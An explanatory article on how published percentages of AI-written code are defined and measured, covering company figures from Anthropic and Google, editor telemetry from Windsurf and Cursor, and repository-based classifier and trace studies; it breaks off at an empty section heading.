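# Measuring the share of code written by AI

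## What the percentage counts

Software companies and researchers regularly publish figures for how much new code AI writes. These figures range from about 30% to nearly 100%, and they often count different things. Each one is an AI code share, the fraction of a body of code that a rule credits to AI. The share depends on how much the AI did, but also on which code is counted and how the rule assigns credit. Publishers often leave the code counted, the rule, or both unstated.

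Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which stores the project's history as a series of commits, or recorded sets of changes. On most teams, someone else must read and approve a proposed change, a step called review, before the team merges it into the main codebase. Some merged code is boilerplate, routine code that is long but needs little thought, such as the lines that copy each field of a web form into a database.

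AI-written code can enter a codebase in several ways, which affects how it is counted. Older tools suggest the rest of the line a programmer is typing, or answer questions in a chat window. A coding agent edits files and runs code by itself to carry out a task. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dates the company's own move from chatbots to agents to 2025. Before that, staff generated short snippets and copied them into their editors. An agent can log every file it changes, but the system that assigns credit may treat a snippet pasted from a chat window as the programmer's own work.

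### The choices behind a share

Anyone who computes an AI code share has to settle five things, even if the published figure mentions none of them.

- The unit can be characters, lines, functions or commits. A count of lines favours whoever writes at length, since a line of boilerplate weighs as much as the hardest line in the program. Commits are cruder. If the rule credits a commit to AI whenever an agent took part, ten AI lines in a change of a thousand are enough.
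- The count can stop at several stages: when a developer accepts a suggestion, when the change enters a commit, when the team merges it, or months later, when somebody checks which code has survived. Code drops out at every step, and a script that someone runs once and deletes never reaches the later ones. Google's and Windsurf's formulas rely on what happens inside the code editor, which is early.
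- The denominator may or may not include lines that neither a person nor an AI model wrote. Many repositories hold a lot of these, for instance lists of software dependencies, or interface code that a tool produces from a specification.
- Edited code needs a rule. When a developer rewrites a line that an agent drafted, the credit can stay with the agent or pass to the developer. Where no log exists at all, researchers have to infer the author from the text of the code with a trained model called a classifier, which makes errors of its own.
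- The population can be one team, the users of one tool, a whole company or every programmer in the world.

An invented example illustrates how much these choices affect the result. An agent drafts 200 lines for a new feature. The developer keeps 150 of them, rewrites 30 of those by hand and types 50 new lines. A build tool, the program that assembles the finished software, then automatically generates another 300 lines. Six months later, 60 of the 120 unedited AI lines remain, along with 60 of the 80 lines the developer wrote or rewrote.

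| What goes into the count | Calculation | AI code share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted lines against lines typed by hand | 150 / (150 + 80) | 65% |
| All lines of AI origin, edited or not | 150 / 200 | 75% |
| AI lines that nobody edited | 120 / 200 | 60% |
| Unedited AI lines, with the generated lines in the denominator | 120 / 500 | 24% |
| Unedited AI lines among those that survive six months | 60 / (60 + 60) | 50% |

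The 65% counts the 30 rewritten lines twice, once as accepted and once as typed, so the denominator is 230 even though the developer and the agent produced only 200 finished lines between them. A counter that logs events as they happen will do this unless it also tracks what later happens to the text. The 50% reflects the loss of half of the agent's lines within six months, compared with a quarter of the developer's.

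The treatment of generated lines affects the share most. If those 300 lines count toward the total but not as AI-written, the share is 120 out of 500, or 24%. But agents run build tools too, and a log that attributes everything in a commit to the agent would count the 300 lines as AI-written, raising the share to 420 out of 500, or 84%. If the unit is the commit and the developer put the whole feature into one, the share is 100%. The choice of population can lower the share just as much. If this developer has three colleagues who use no AI and write 200 lines each, the 60% becomes 120 out of 800, or 15%, for the team.

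All of these numbers are correct. The 75% measures how much of the feature began as agent output, and the 60% measures how much of it the developer left unchanged. A reader could want to know either. Problems arise when people cite a percentage without its definition, or compare two percentages with different definitions and treat the difference as a trend.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic is a useful case because several figures exist for the same company over about eighteen months, and the definition shifts along the way.

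The series starts with a forecast from March 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), a public interview, the company's chief executive said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He was more guarded about the next step, saying that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. Programmers would still have to specify the conditions and the overall design, so "writing" here meant producing the text of the code. Amodei did not specify the unit of measurement, the stage at which code would be counted, or whose code he meant. The forecast looks much worse if he meant all the code in the world.

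About six months later, reporters at The Information asked Claude how the prediction had held up, for a column on the subject, and it gave the prediction an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence for either number, but the gap between them illustrates how much the share can depend on the stage at which code is counted. The reporters also asked Rahul Sonwalkar, founder of the data-analysis startup Julius AI, who would not have been surprised by 90% for frontend code, the part of an app that users see, but thought the share for the backend was significantly lower. His 90% included code that AI had written "or initially drafted in some way", which is the generous rule for edited code.

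Amodei was speaking about Anthropic itself. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, a range that includes both the 90% he had forecast and figures below it. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Several news articles reported the 90% as a figure for the whole company.

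Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the claim that same month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He thought that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. Both figures could be true if, for example, three teams in ten were at 90%, the other seven were at 35%, and all ten merged the same amount, which would give an average of 51.5%. Greenblatt drew on Amodei's public remarks and on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so his 50% is an informed judgment, not a measurement. He defined merged code as code in a codebase that other employees might use or that the company might deploy in some way.

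Greenblatt also estimated AI's share of all code that was at all useful, including scripts that run only once. He said this share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. If AI wrote 50 of every 100 merged lines and every line of the scripts, there would have to be 400 lines of script per 100 merged lines for the share to reach 90%. Passing 70%, the midpoint between his two numbers, would take only about 67. Either amount is conceivable at a company where an agent can write a throwaway script in seconds. Greenblatt called this share hard to measure because hardly anyone keeps a record of such scripts.

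Redwood Research's post also describes what a fair test of the forecast would count, in more detail than most published figures do. The test would cover code that Anthropic produces in the sort of work its human employees sometimes do or might otherwise have done, probably as measured by commits to the relevant repositories. It would exclude synthetic training data and code that models output during their own training, and probably one-off scripts too. It would include extra code that nobody would have written without AI, provided it is the kind of thing a person might have written. Greenblatt's example is a web page for browsing experiment results. Including such code is debatable, because the share can then rise when AI makes optional code easier to produce, even if people write just as much by hand. Say a team writes 50 lines by hand and has an agent write 50, for a share of 50%. If the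 agent then adds 400 lines of optional web pages, the share rises to 90% while the team still writes 50 lines by hand.

Greenblatt also argued that an offhand figure from Amodei deserves less trust than a precise one in an official document, because Amodei gains if people think his prediction came true or that AI is progressing fast. If Anthropic considered the number important, Greenblatt wrote, the company should publish it somewhere more credible and specify how it was measured.

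The June 2026 essay defines much of what its percentage counts. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had authored more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. A footnote defines the figure as "the share of lines merged to production that can be attributed to Claude", which specifies the unit (lines), the stage (merged) and the population (the whole company). According to the same footnote, the company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code. If Claude wrote all of that additional code, one line of it for each merged line would raise the share from 80% to 90%.

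The footnote gives two reasons for regarding the 80% as conservative. First, the attribution pipeline, the system that credits lines to Claude, has gaps, so the lines it misses end up in the remainder and appear to be human-written. Second, the remainder also includes auto-generated code and similar material that no person wrote by hand. So people did not type all of the other 20%.

Anthropic does not give the size of either effect, but even modest values can change the percentage substantially. Suppose that of every 100 merged lines, the pipeline credits 80 to Claude, and the other 20 include 4 that Claude wrote and 8 that were auto-generated. Claude then wrote 84 of the 92 lines that were not auto-generated, or 91%. A strict count of 80% and a claim of 90% could therefore describe the same merged code, even without the scripts.

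The footnote has no rule for edited lines, so the 80% might instead overstate Claude's share. If a line stays credited to Claude after an engineer has reworked it, the figure includes some human labour, as the 75% does in the invented example. According to the essay, engineers direct and review more than they type, and they correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, so this effect is probably small at Anthropic. It could be large at a company whose developers treat AI output as a rough draft.

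Greenblatt had guessed that the share, reasonably defined, would reach 90% 9 to 15 months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. The May figure of "more than 80%" falls within that period. Whether it supports the guess depends on the size of the two corrections and on how far above 80% the share was.

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's *S-1*, the registration document for its public share listing, dated 26 October 2026. The number appeared a day later in the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), though that headline refers to Claude's code, a narrower category than Anthropic's code. An amended filing followed on 2 November. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the filing in Spanish, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

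Europa Press does not define "contributions". It also quotes a passage on the growth in code per engineer, which refers to code contributed to the company's codebase and so suggests merged code. But "contributions" could still mean lines, commits or whole merged changes, and could include experimental code that the 80% figure excluded. The rise from over 80% in May to over 90% in September may be a real increase in what Claude writes, but it may also come partly from a better attribution pipeline or a looser definition. The published numbers are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Because a prospectus carries legal liability for false statements, the figure now has the official standing that Greenblatt wanted, but the June footnote is still more specific.

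### The 41% figure

Anthropic's figures all concern Anthropic, but the more widely repeated claim that AI now generates 41% of all code seems to rest on data from a narrower group. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach traces the claim to Emad Mostaque, founder of the AI company Stability AI. According to this secondhand account, Mostaque took a figure from GitHub, the largest host of software repositories, and applied it to all code. GitHub's figure covered only developers who already used Copilot, its AI coding assistant, and they were then a fraction of GitHub's users.

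The size of the error depends on how many developers used Copilot and how much code they wrote. If they were a third of all developers and each wrote as much as other developers did, 41% of their code would be less than 14% of the total. The true share could have been somewhat higher because other people used other AI tools, but a figure that covers only Copilot users can't be used to work out how much higher.

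Dubach suggests 26.9% as a better guide. The figure comes from the developer-analytics company DX and covers production code across 4.2 million developers. Dubach notes that other estimates also fall between 25% and 30%, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the estimates differ in unit, population and date and could be close by chance. One covers Python functions by US contributors to GitHub in late 2024, and another covers new code at Google. All of them are far below the share Anthropic reports for itself in 2026.

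Press reports also applied the 41% to a different stage of coding than the one GitHub had measured. According to Dubach, GitHub had counted code that Copilot users accepted, and a developer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. So even for Copilot users, the figure measured accepted code, some of which may never have reached a commit.

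## Counts made inside the code editor

Many published shares come from editor telemetry, the usage data that a code editor records about typing, pasting and accepted AI suggestions. AI text is easiest to distinguish from typed text in the editor, because the software can record the source of each character as it is inserted. The disadvantage is that the code is counted at insertion, before any later edits or deletions.

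### Google's character count

*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula that Google uses for its internal editor. The formula divides the characters that developers accept from AI suggestions by the sum of accepted, typed and pasted characters. It excludes pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. An earlier version, in *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024), left all pasted text out of the denominator.

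For the same four weeks of March 2025, the share of code written by AI at Google was 28.7% with pasted text in the denominator and 70.6% without it. Both figures are for code completion, the feature that suggests how to continue the code at the cursor.

Together, the two results show how much developers pasted. Accepted characters were 70.6% of accepted plus typed characters, so developers typed 0.294 / 0.706, or about 0.42 characters, for each one they accepted. Accepted characters were 28.7% of the total that included pasted text, so that total was 1 / 0.287, or about 3.48 characters for each one accepted. Subtracting the accepted character and the 0.42 typed ones leaves about 2.07 pasted. Pasted text therefore made up about 59% of the total, AI suggestions 29% and typing 12%. Google's developers pasted roughly five times as much as they typed, even with the largest pastes excluded.

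Whether pasted text belongs in the denominator depends on where it came from, and Tabachnyk and colleagues do not break it down by source. Moving a function from one file to another produces no new code, so counting it misleadingly lowers AI's share. But developers also paste answers from chatbots, and the formula treats that text as not written by AI. If a fifth of the pasted characters came from chatbots, AI's true share of the full total was about 41%, not 28.7%.

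Google researchers Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) reported in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* that single-line suggestions supplied 2.6% of new code among more than 10,000 Google developers, and multi-line suggestions supplied 0.6% in a smaller group. The researchers measured code in characters but did not say how they treated pasted code. By June 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk put the share at Google at 50%, excluding pastes, which means developers were accepting one AI character for each one they typed.

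On Google's earnings call in October 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2024) said that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code", which engineers then reviewed and accepted. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he put the share at around 30% in April 2025 and 75% in April 2026. *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) gives 50% for autumn 2025.

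| Date | Who gave the figure | AI code share | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | Researchers | 2.6% | Characters, single-line suggestions; pastes not specified |
| June 2024 | Researchers | 50% | Characters, pastes excluded |
| October 2024 | Executives | Over 25% | None given |
| March 2025 | Researchers | 28.7% | Characters, shorter pastes included |
| March 2025 | Researchers | 70.6% | Characters, pastes excluded |
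| April 2025 | Executives | About 30% | None given |
| Autumn 2025 | Executives | About 50% | None given |
| April 2026 | Executives | 75% | None given |

The executives' statements did not specify a unit or a denominator. Even "reviewed and accepted" could mean that an engineer accepted a suggestion in the editor or approved a finished change in review.

Read as a single series, the table shows AI's share falling by about half in the summer of 2024, which is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that the executives were counting pasted text and the researchers, at that point, were not. The 28.7% for March 2025 falls between Pichai's figures for October 2024 and April 2025, while 70.6% is far from both. This explanation is an inference based only on the match between the numbers.

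The meaning of the 75% depends on whether pastes were counted in the denominator. If the executives counted them throughout, typed and pasted text together fell from about 2.5 characters per AI character in March 2025 to a third of a character in April 2026, a large change in thirteen months. If they had dropped pastes by April 2026, 75% is only slightly above the 70.6% of the year before. Agents make the comparison harder still, because the March 2025 figures cover only completion, whereas Pichai, as quoted by Semafor, called the company's 2026 workflow "truly agentic".

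The series may end there. When a podcast host asked Pichai in autumn 2026 to update the old 25% figure, he called it "like meaningless" because AI now influences all the code Google touches. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that he instead cited a one-third drop in rollbacks (changes that engineers have to undo) in the four weeks after Google launched a new model. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) also describes a move to tracking productivity and quality.

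### Windsurf's percentage of code written

Windsurf, a code editor from the company Cognition, gives its business customers a number called the percentage of code written. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* defines it as W / (W + D), where W is the number of new bytes that came from accepted AI output and D is the number that the developer typed. (In most code a byte is one character.) Windsurf measures both at each commit, so W excludes AI text that the developer has already deleted. Any bytes that the developer typed while editing AI text count toward D. Google's formula has no such correction, since it counts a character as soon as a developer accepts it. Windsurf excludes large pastes and file moves from both W and D.

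Until June 2025, Cognition left code written by its agent out of the calculation. W, the number of bytes credited to AI, covered only accepted autocomplete suggestions, and most customers saw a share of 30% to 50%. On 12 June, Cognition added the agent's edits to W, and the shares rose sharply overnight. In an invented example, a developer types 120 bytes, accepts 80 from autocomplete and has the agent write 1,800. The share is 80 / 200, or 40%, under the old rule and 1,880 / 2,000, or 94%, under the new one.

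Cognition reported an AI share of 94% for its own staff overall but 41% in the plugins that lack an agent, and it told customers to expect 85% or more. It attributed the gap between 94% and 41% to the greater value of agents. Some of that gap is probably real, because an agent can write whole files while autocomplete only continues a line. But staff may also pick the agent for long, routine jobs, so the two percentages may not compare the tools on the same work.

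Cognition acknowledges several limits of its number. It expects AI to write mostly boilerplate, which can run to ten or a hundred times the length of the core logic. If AI wrote all the boilerplate and people wrote all the logic, those ratios would give AI shares of 91% and 99%. Documentation counts as code, and a few employees trying out toy projects can raise the figure for a whole organisation. Windsurf also measures only within the current session, so it doesn't detect when somebody commits AI code today and rewrites it next week. Cognition says that changes in the number over weeks are informative even though its level is not.

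Cognition also claims that it can't easily game the number, since fewer, shorter or worse results would all lower W. But this means that longer results would raise it. If the AI used twice as many bytes for the same features, a share of 41% would become 58%, and 94% would become 97%. Developers might delete the extra code before committing, but they leave plenty of wordy code in place because it works well enough.

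Another possible weakness is that D counts only what the developer types. Editors close brackets, indent lines and complete names automatically, and Cognition does not specify who gets credit for those characters. If neither the developer nor the agent does, the formula understates the developer's share. Suppose a developer and the agent each write a 400-byte file, and the editor supplies 100 of the developer's bytes. The agent's share is then 400 / 700, or 57%, when a fair count would give half.

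An undercount like that would matter less when the published share is close to 100%. If a quarter of human-written bytes went uncounted, a published 94% would correspond to a true share of about 92%, while a published 41% would correspond to about 34%.

Cognition's rule for file moves leaves open how to count code that the agent moves. If the agent moves a function by rewriting it in another file, the copy might count as an accepted agent edit. Reorganizing a project would then raise the measured AI share even though the AI wrote nothing new.

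### Cursor's line matching

According to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*, the Cursor editor stores a signature of every line that its autocomplete or agent suggests. When the same developer later commits code, Cursor compares the changed lines with the stored signatures. Matching lines count as "Cursor AI", and all other lines count as "Other".

"Other" includes much more than code typed by people. It also includes code from competing AI tools and the output of build tools. Cursor's own code can be counted there too, if an automatic formatter has changed its layout, since the signature may no longer match, or if the developer commits from a different machine. These errors all lower the measured AI share. Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, which lets large customers download the data, labels the remainder "non-AI", but the matching can't establish that.

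The measured AI share could also be too high. The log holds lines that Cursor suggested, whether or not the developer accepted them, so if someone rejects a suggestion and then types the same line, it might be credited to AI. Short lines that recur throughout a program, such as a lone closing bracket, would be especially easy to match by accident.

Matching by line also gives AI full credit for lines it barely touched. If an agent changes the style of quotation marks on 40 lines that a developer wrote by hand, all 40 lines match stored signatures, so Cursor counts them as AI code.

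Like Cognition, Cursor has changed how it counts. In a thread on its forum, *Dashboard AI Share of Committed Code metrics changed*, a customer noticed that the dashboard had once shown an AI share of 18% for October 2025 but now showed about 40% for the same month. Cursor replied that it had refined the calculation over time and that different filters could also affect the number. A manager comparing an old screenshot with a new one could have mistaken a change in the software for a doubling in AI use.

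### Acceptance rates and accepted lines

Vendors also report acceptance rates, the fraction of suggestions that developers keep. An acceptance rate is sometimes mistaken for the share of code written by AI, which it can't measure because it leaves out the code developers write themselves. A developer who accepts 45% of suggestions might get nearly all their code from AI or hardly any.

In Google's 2022 data, developers accepted 34% of multi-line suggestions and 25% of single-line ones, yet the single-line feature supplied over four times as large a share of the code. Definitions of the acceptance rate also vary. Google counts a suggestion as rejected only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so suggestions that disappear sooner because the developer is typing fast do not lower the rate. By March 2025, Google's acceptance rate for code completion had reached 45%.

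A vendor can raise the acceptance rate without improving the product. Cognition notes that a tool can offer shorter suggestions or show only high-confidence ones. Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions of equal length and developers accept 40. If it shows only the 30 most likely to be accepted and developers accept 24, the acceptance rate doubles to 80%, but the amount of AI code falls by 40%. Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google guarded against this by aiming to raise AI's share of characters while holding the acceptance rate steady.

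The definition of acceptance is also less obvious than it sounds. GitHub counts a click on the Copy button in its Copilot assistant as an acceptance, even if the developer never pastes the code, but it doesn't count selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C. Developers may also accept code without reading it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Some of those users presumably still review the code before merging it, but their accepted lines no longer reflect a person's decision to keep each change.

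Dividing accepted lines by merged lines causes more confusion, because the result can exceed 100%. Span's *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines* explains how this happens in Span's software for monitoring engineering teams. The numerator includes every line added or deleted in a suggestion that a developer accepts, while the denominator includes only lines added or deleted in the changes that the team merges. Suppose a developer accepts 100 new lines, dislikes them, and accepts a second version that deletes those and adds 100 others. The developer has now accepted 300 lines. If the team merges the second version unchanged, the merged change has 100 lines and the ratio is 300%.

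Span calls a ratio above 100% a positive sign of AI adoption, but it might equally be a sign of wasted effort. A ratio below 100% can also mislead. If developers accept 80 AI lines, delete 40 of them and merge 100 lines in all, the ratio is 80%, but AI wrote 40% of the merged lines.

The editor's counts of suggested and accepted lines are sometimes inconsistent. In another forum thread, *What do Agent AI Stats (Today) and Tab AI Stats actually measure?*, a Cursor user reported an acceptance rate of 217%, with 772 lines accepted out of 356 suggested. Cursor replied that different events update the two totals and that the mismatch was a known anomaly.

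### Who gains from a high number

Vendors most obviously benefit from reporting a high share of AI-written code. A customer who sees that a tool wrote 90% of its code is more likely to renew the contract, and the vendor usually decides what counts. Cognition's decision to include agent edits was reasonable, since the old number excluded them and was nearly useless for anyone who used the agent. But the change also gave the company a figure to contrast with the 30% to 50% that it says competitors quote. Google has a similar interest because it sells AI models to other companies and announces its own share to investors and customers.

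Employers also add pressure by setting targets. Meta's reported goal for 2026 is for 65% of its engineers to rely on AI for over three-quarters of the code they commit. If every engineer commits the same amount and the remaining 35% use no AI, Meta could meet this goal with a company-wide AI share of about 49%. That is below Google's 75%, although Semafor describes Meta as aiming for similar levels.

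An engineer who has to reach 75% can do so easily. If the employer uses Cursor's line matching, the engineer can have the agent restyle the quotation marks in old files. With Windsurf's count, the engineer could generate a lot of documentation. Neither requires dishonesty, since an engineer who hands every small chore to the agent gets the same result.

Some staff may prefer a low recorded share of AI-written code. Semafor reports that Snap cut its planned hiring immediately after reaching 65% AI-generated code. Engineers who expect the same at their own company could keep their recorded share down by asking a chatbot for code and retyping it. There is little evidence on how often people manipulate their share in either direction, but a share that managers use to judge staff is probably less accurate than one that nobody acts on.

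### What the editor does not record

An editor's count usually covers only that editor's own AI. A developer who works in Cursor but runs another company's agent in a terminal will appear on Cursor's dashboard to write a lot of code by hand. GitHub's Copilot charts leave out even Copilot's own command-line tool. They also show how many lines AI changed but not how many people changed, so a company that wants to calculate AI's share has to find the total elsewhere. As more work moves to agents that run outside the editor, these gaps could become larger than the errors in crediting lines to AI or to people.

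Windsurf's formula also leaves out deleted code, because it counts only new bytes. Removing 500 lines of obsolete code can be worth more than adding 50, but Cognition acknowledges that it has no good way to measure the value of deletions.

Editor counts miss help that produces no code. If a developer spends an hour with a model working out why a server crashes and then types a one-line fix, the editor counts that line as the developer's, although the model may have done most of the work. Editor counts also miss the developer's design work. If a developer spends an hour on a design and an agent types 500 lines from it in a minute, the editor counts all 500 as AI-written.

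## Estimates made from repositories

Outsiders can't see a company's editor telemetry or attribution pipeline, but anyone can download a public repository. Researchers estimate AI's share of public code either by using a classifier to judge from the text whether a human or AI wrote it, or by searching for AI traces, which are explicit signs such as a commit that names an agent as co-author. A classifier can assess code whose origin nobody recorded, but it mistakes some human code for AI code and some AI code for human code. Traces are rarely wrong, but searching for them misses the large amount of AI code that has none.

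### A classifier for Python functions

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job). They applied it to Python code that developers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub from 2019 to 2024. *Science* published a revised version (Daniotti et al., 2026) in January 2026.

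To train the classifier, the researchers needed functions known to be written by people or by AI. They collected about 4,000 human-written functions, mostly from 2018, before capable code models existed, and the rest from two later sets of programming exercises. They then had one language model describe each function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. The second model was not given the original code, so it could not copy it. Both functions did the same job, which pushed the classifier to tell them apart by how they were written rather than by what they did.

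The classifier is built on GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code that turns a function into a list of numbers based on its text, its comments and how data moves between its variables. The researchers added a layer that converts those numbers into a probability of AI authorship, then fine-tuned the whole model on 80% of their examples.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.964 on the other 20%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen AI function a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The researchers also used these held-out examples to pick the best version of the model, which may have inflated the AUC slightly. AUC doesn't measure how often the classifier mistakes human code for AI code, because that depends on the cutoff score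 chosen for labeling code as AI-written.

The researchers classified a function only if a commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. This avoids most cases where old and new code are mixed, but leaves out every small edit. The result is AI's share of the functions that are new or almost entirely rewritten, which could differ a lot from its share of lines. If AI wrote 30 of 100 functions, averaging 20 lines each, and people wrote the other 70, averaging 10 lines each, AI wrote 46% of the lines.

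The preprint covered 31 million functions from 80 million commits by 200,000 developers, while the *Science* version covers 5 million functions from 31 million commits by about 160,000 developers. *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, lists the revised figures by country.

| Country | AI share of functions, preprint | AI share of functions, *Science* version |
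| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 30.1% | 29% |
| Germany | 24.3% | 23% |
| France | 23.2% | 24% |
| India | 21.6% | 20% |
| Russia | 15.4% | 15% |
| China | 11.7% | 12% |

These figures are all for the end of 2024. They changed little between versions even though the later version covered much less code, which suggests that they don't depend heavily on which commits the researchers sampled. But both versions use the same method, so a flaw in the classifier would affect both.

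In the *Science* version, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their functions, compared with 27% for the most experienced. The US share had been about 5% in 2022. The data stop just before coding agents spread in 2025, so the 29% mostly reflects autocomplete and code pasted from chatbots. The researchers also used the same data to estimate how many commits AI had added.

### Correcting for classifier errors

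A classifier flags some human-written functions as AI-written and misses some AI-written ones, so the fraction it flags has to be corrected to estimate AI's share. Daniotti and colleagues do this using two rates from their labelled examples. The true positive rate is the fraction of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of human-written functions that it wrongly flags.

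The detected share is the sum of the AI functions caught and the human functions wrongly flagged:

detected share = true positive rate × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (detected share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose AI wrote 30 of 100 functions, and a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions but wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. It catches 27 of the 30 AI-written functions and wrongly flags 7 of the 70 human-written ones, so it flags 34% of the functions. The correction gives (34 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 30%, which is the true share.

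The correction works only if the rates measured on the labelled examples also hold for the code being judged. In the next table, which uses invented rates, the detected share stays at 34% while the classifier's real performance varies.

| Real true positive rate | Real false positive rate | True share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 15% | 25% |
| 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 70% | 15% | 35% |

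A researcher who still assumed 90% and 10% would report 30% in all four cases.

The false positive rate could rise because people's coding style has changed since 2018. Programmers may have adopted automatic formatters or picked up habits from reading AI code, and either could make human code look more like a model's. This is hard to check for 2024 because no large body of code from that year is known to be human. However, the corrected US share was about zero in 2020, so the error rates seem to have been accurate for real code at that point. The share then jumped after the releases of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, whereas a gradual change in human style would produce a gradual rise.

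Errors in the false positive rate matter more where AI use is low. With the assumed true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 10%, a country with a reported share of 12% has a detected share of 19.6%. If its false positive rate is actually 15%, the true share is about 6%, half the reported figure. The same error lowers a reported share of 30% by only about a sixth. The ranking of countries could therefore be right while the ratios between them are quite inaccurate, especially if programming style differs between countries.

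Newer models can lower the estimate instead, because a classifier trained on GPT-4's output may miss their code. In the *Science* version, Daniotti et al. tested their classifier on newer models and on real chatbot conversations. It still worked, with somewhat lower accuracy, and retraining it on the newer models' code helped. The replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), list the newer models as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3. These are all well behind the models developers use now, so estimating the share for 2026 would require retraining and retesting the classifier first.

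Code that people edit before committing is probably harder to recognise than the code in these tests, because chat logs record a model's code before anyone edits it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, collected code that developers had labelled as AI-generated in comments, and matched it with older human code of similar size from the same repositories. Across 77 measures, most differences in structure were tiny, and much smaller than earlier laboratory studies had reported. Mao and colleagues suggest that developers rework AI code until it fits the surrounding code. A classifier that combines many small differences might still tell the two apart, but the small differences are a reason to doubt that an AUC measured on unedited output would hold for committed code. The AI files had more comments, partly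 because the researchers found those files through their comments.

Detectors also perform poorly on code that differs from their training data. *Droid* (2025) assembled over a million code samples from 43 models in seven programming languages, including code that people and AI wrote together and samples designed to evade detection. Existing detectors failed to generalise to such varied code. The Python classifier therefore can't be assumed to work on JavaScript, and even a perfect measurement of open-source Python wouldn't show how much code AI writes in other languages or inside companies.

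### Searching for AI traces

Many coding agents mark their work, which makes a different method possible. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of AI. They looked for files that give agents instructions, such as CLAUDE.md, and for commits that list an agent as author or in a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of the message. They also checked pull requests (changes submitted for review) for branch names and labels that certain agents use. Every project had at least 10 stars (bookmarks from other users), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some recent activity, which excludes most projects on GitHub.

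On 21 February 2026, 22.20% of the projects had at least one trace of AI use. Two of the researchers checked about 400 flagged commits by hand and judged that only 2% had clearly been flagged by mistake. The error rate for pull requests was lower. The main problem is AI use that leaves no trace, which the team tries to allow for with an upper estimate of 28.66%.

A follow-up study, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), shows how the upper estimate is calculated. By early April 2026, 18,768 of the older projects had agent files or listed them among the files to leave out of the repository. Somebody had evidently set up an agent in these projects, yet only 65% of them also had a marked commit. Another 15,015 projects had marked commits but no agent files. If marked commits also reveal only 65% of the projects that use agents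 but have no agent files, there are 15,015 / 0.65, or about 23,000, of those projects. This is the classifier correction with a false positive rate of zero, and it raises the estimate from 26% to 33% of projects. Even that may be low, since a developer who keeps agent files out of a project may also be more likely to turn off the agent's signature.

Adoption is rising fast by this measure. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) put it at 15% to 19% in mid-October 2025. The follow-up found traces in 72% to 76% of projects created after August 2025. But that sample probably overrepresents agent users, because a project only a few months old had to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines to be included. One developer accounted for 110 of the new projects with traces, more than Microsoft did.

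February's upper estimate of 29% is a share of projects, so it isn't comparable to the classifier's 29% for US Python functions. A project counts in full if it has even one agent file or marked commit. Among the older projects with agent files, 54% had marks on 5% or fewer of their commits since adopting an agent, and only 20% had marks on more than a fifth.

The share of projects that use agents can be much higher than the share of code written by AI. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally active projects, if 30 use agents for a tenth of their commits, AI assists with 3% of all commits. In the older projects, the median AI-assisted commit added 30 lines and the median human one added 10. If every commit were the median size for its type, the AI-assisted commits would contain about 8% of the added lines. Even this estimate counts every line in a marked commit as AI-written.

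### How defaults and habits move the count

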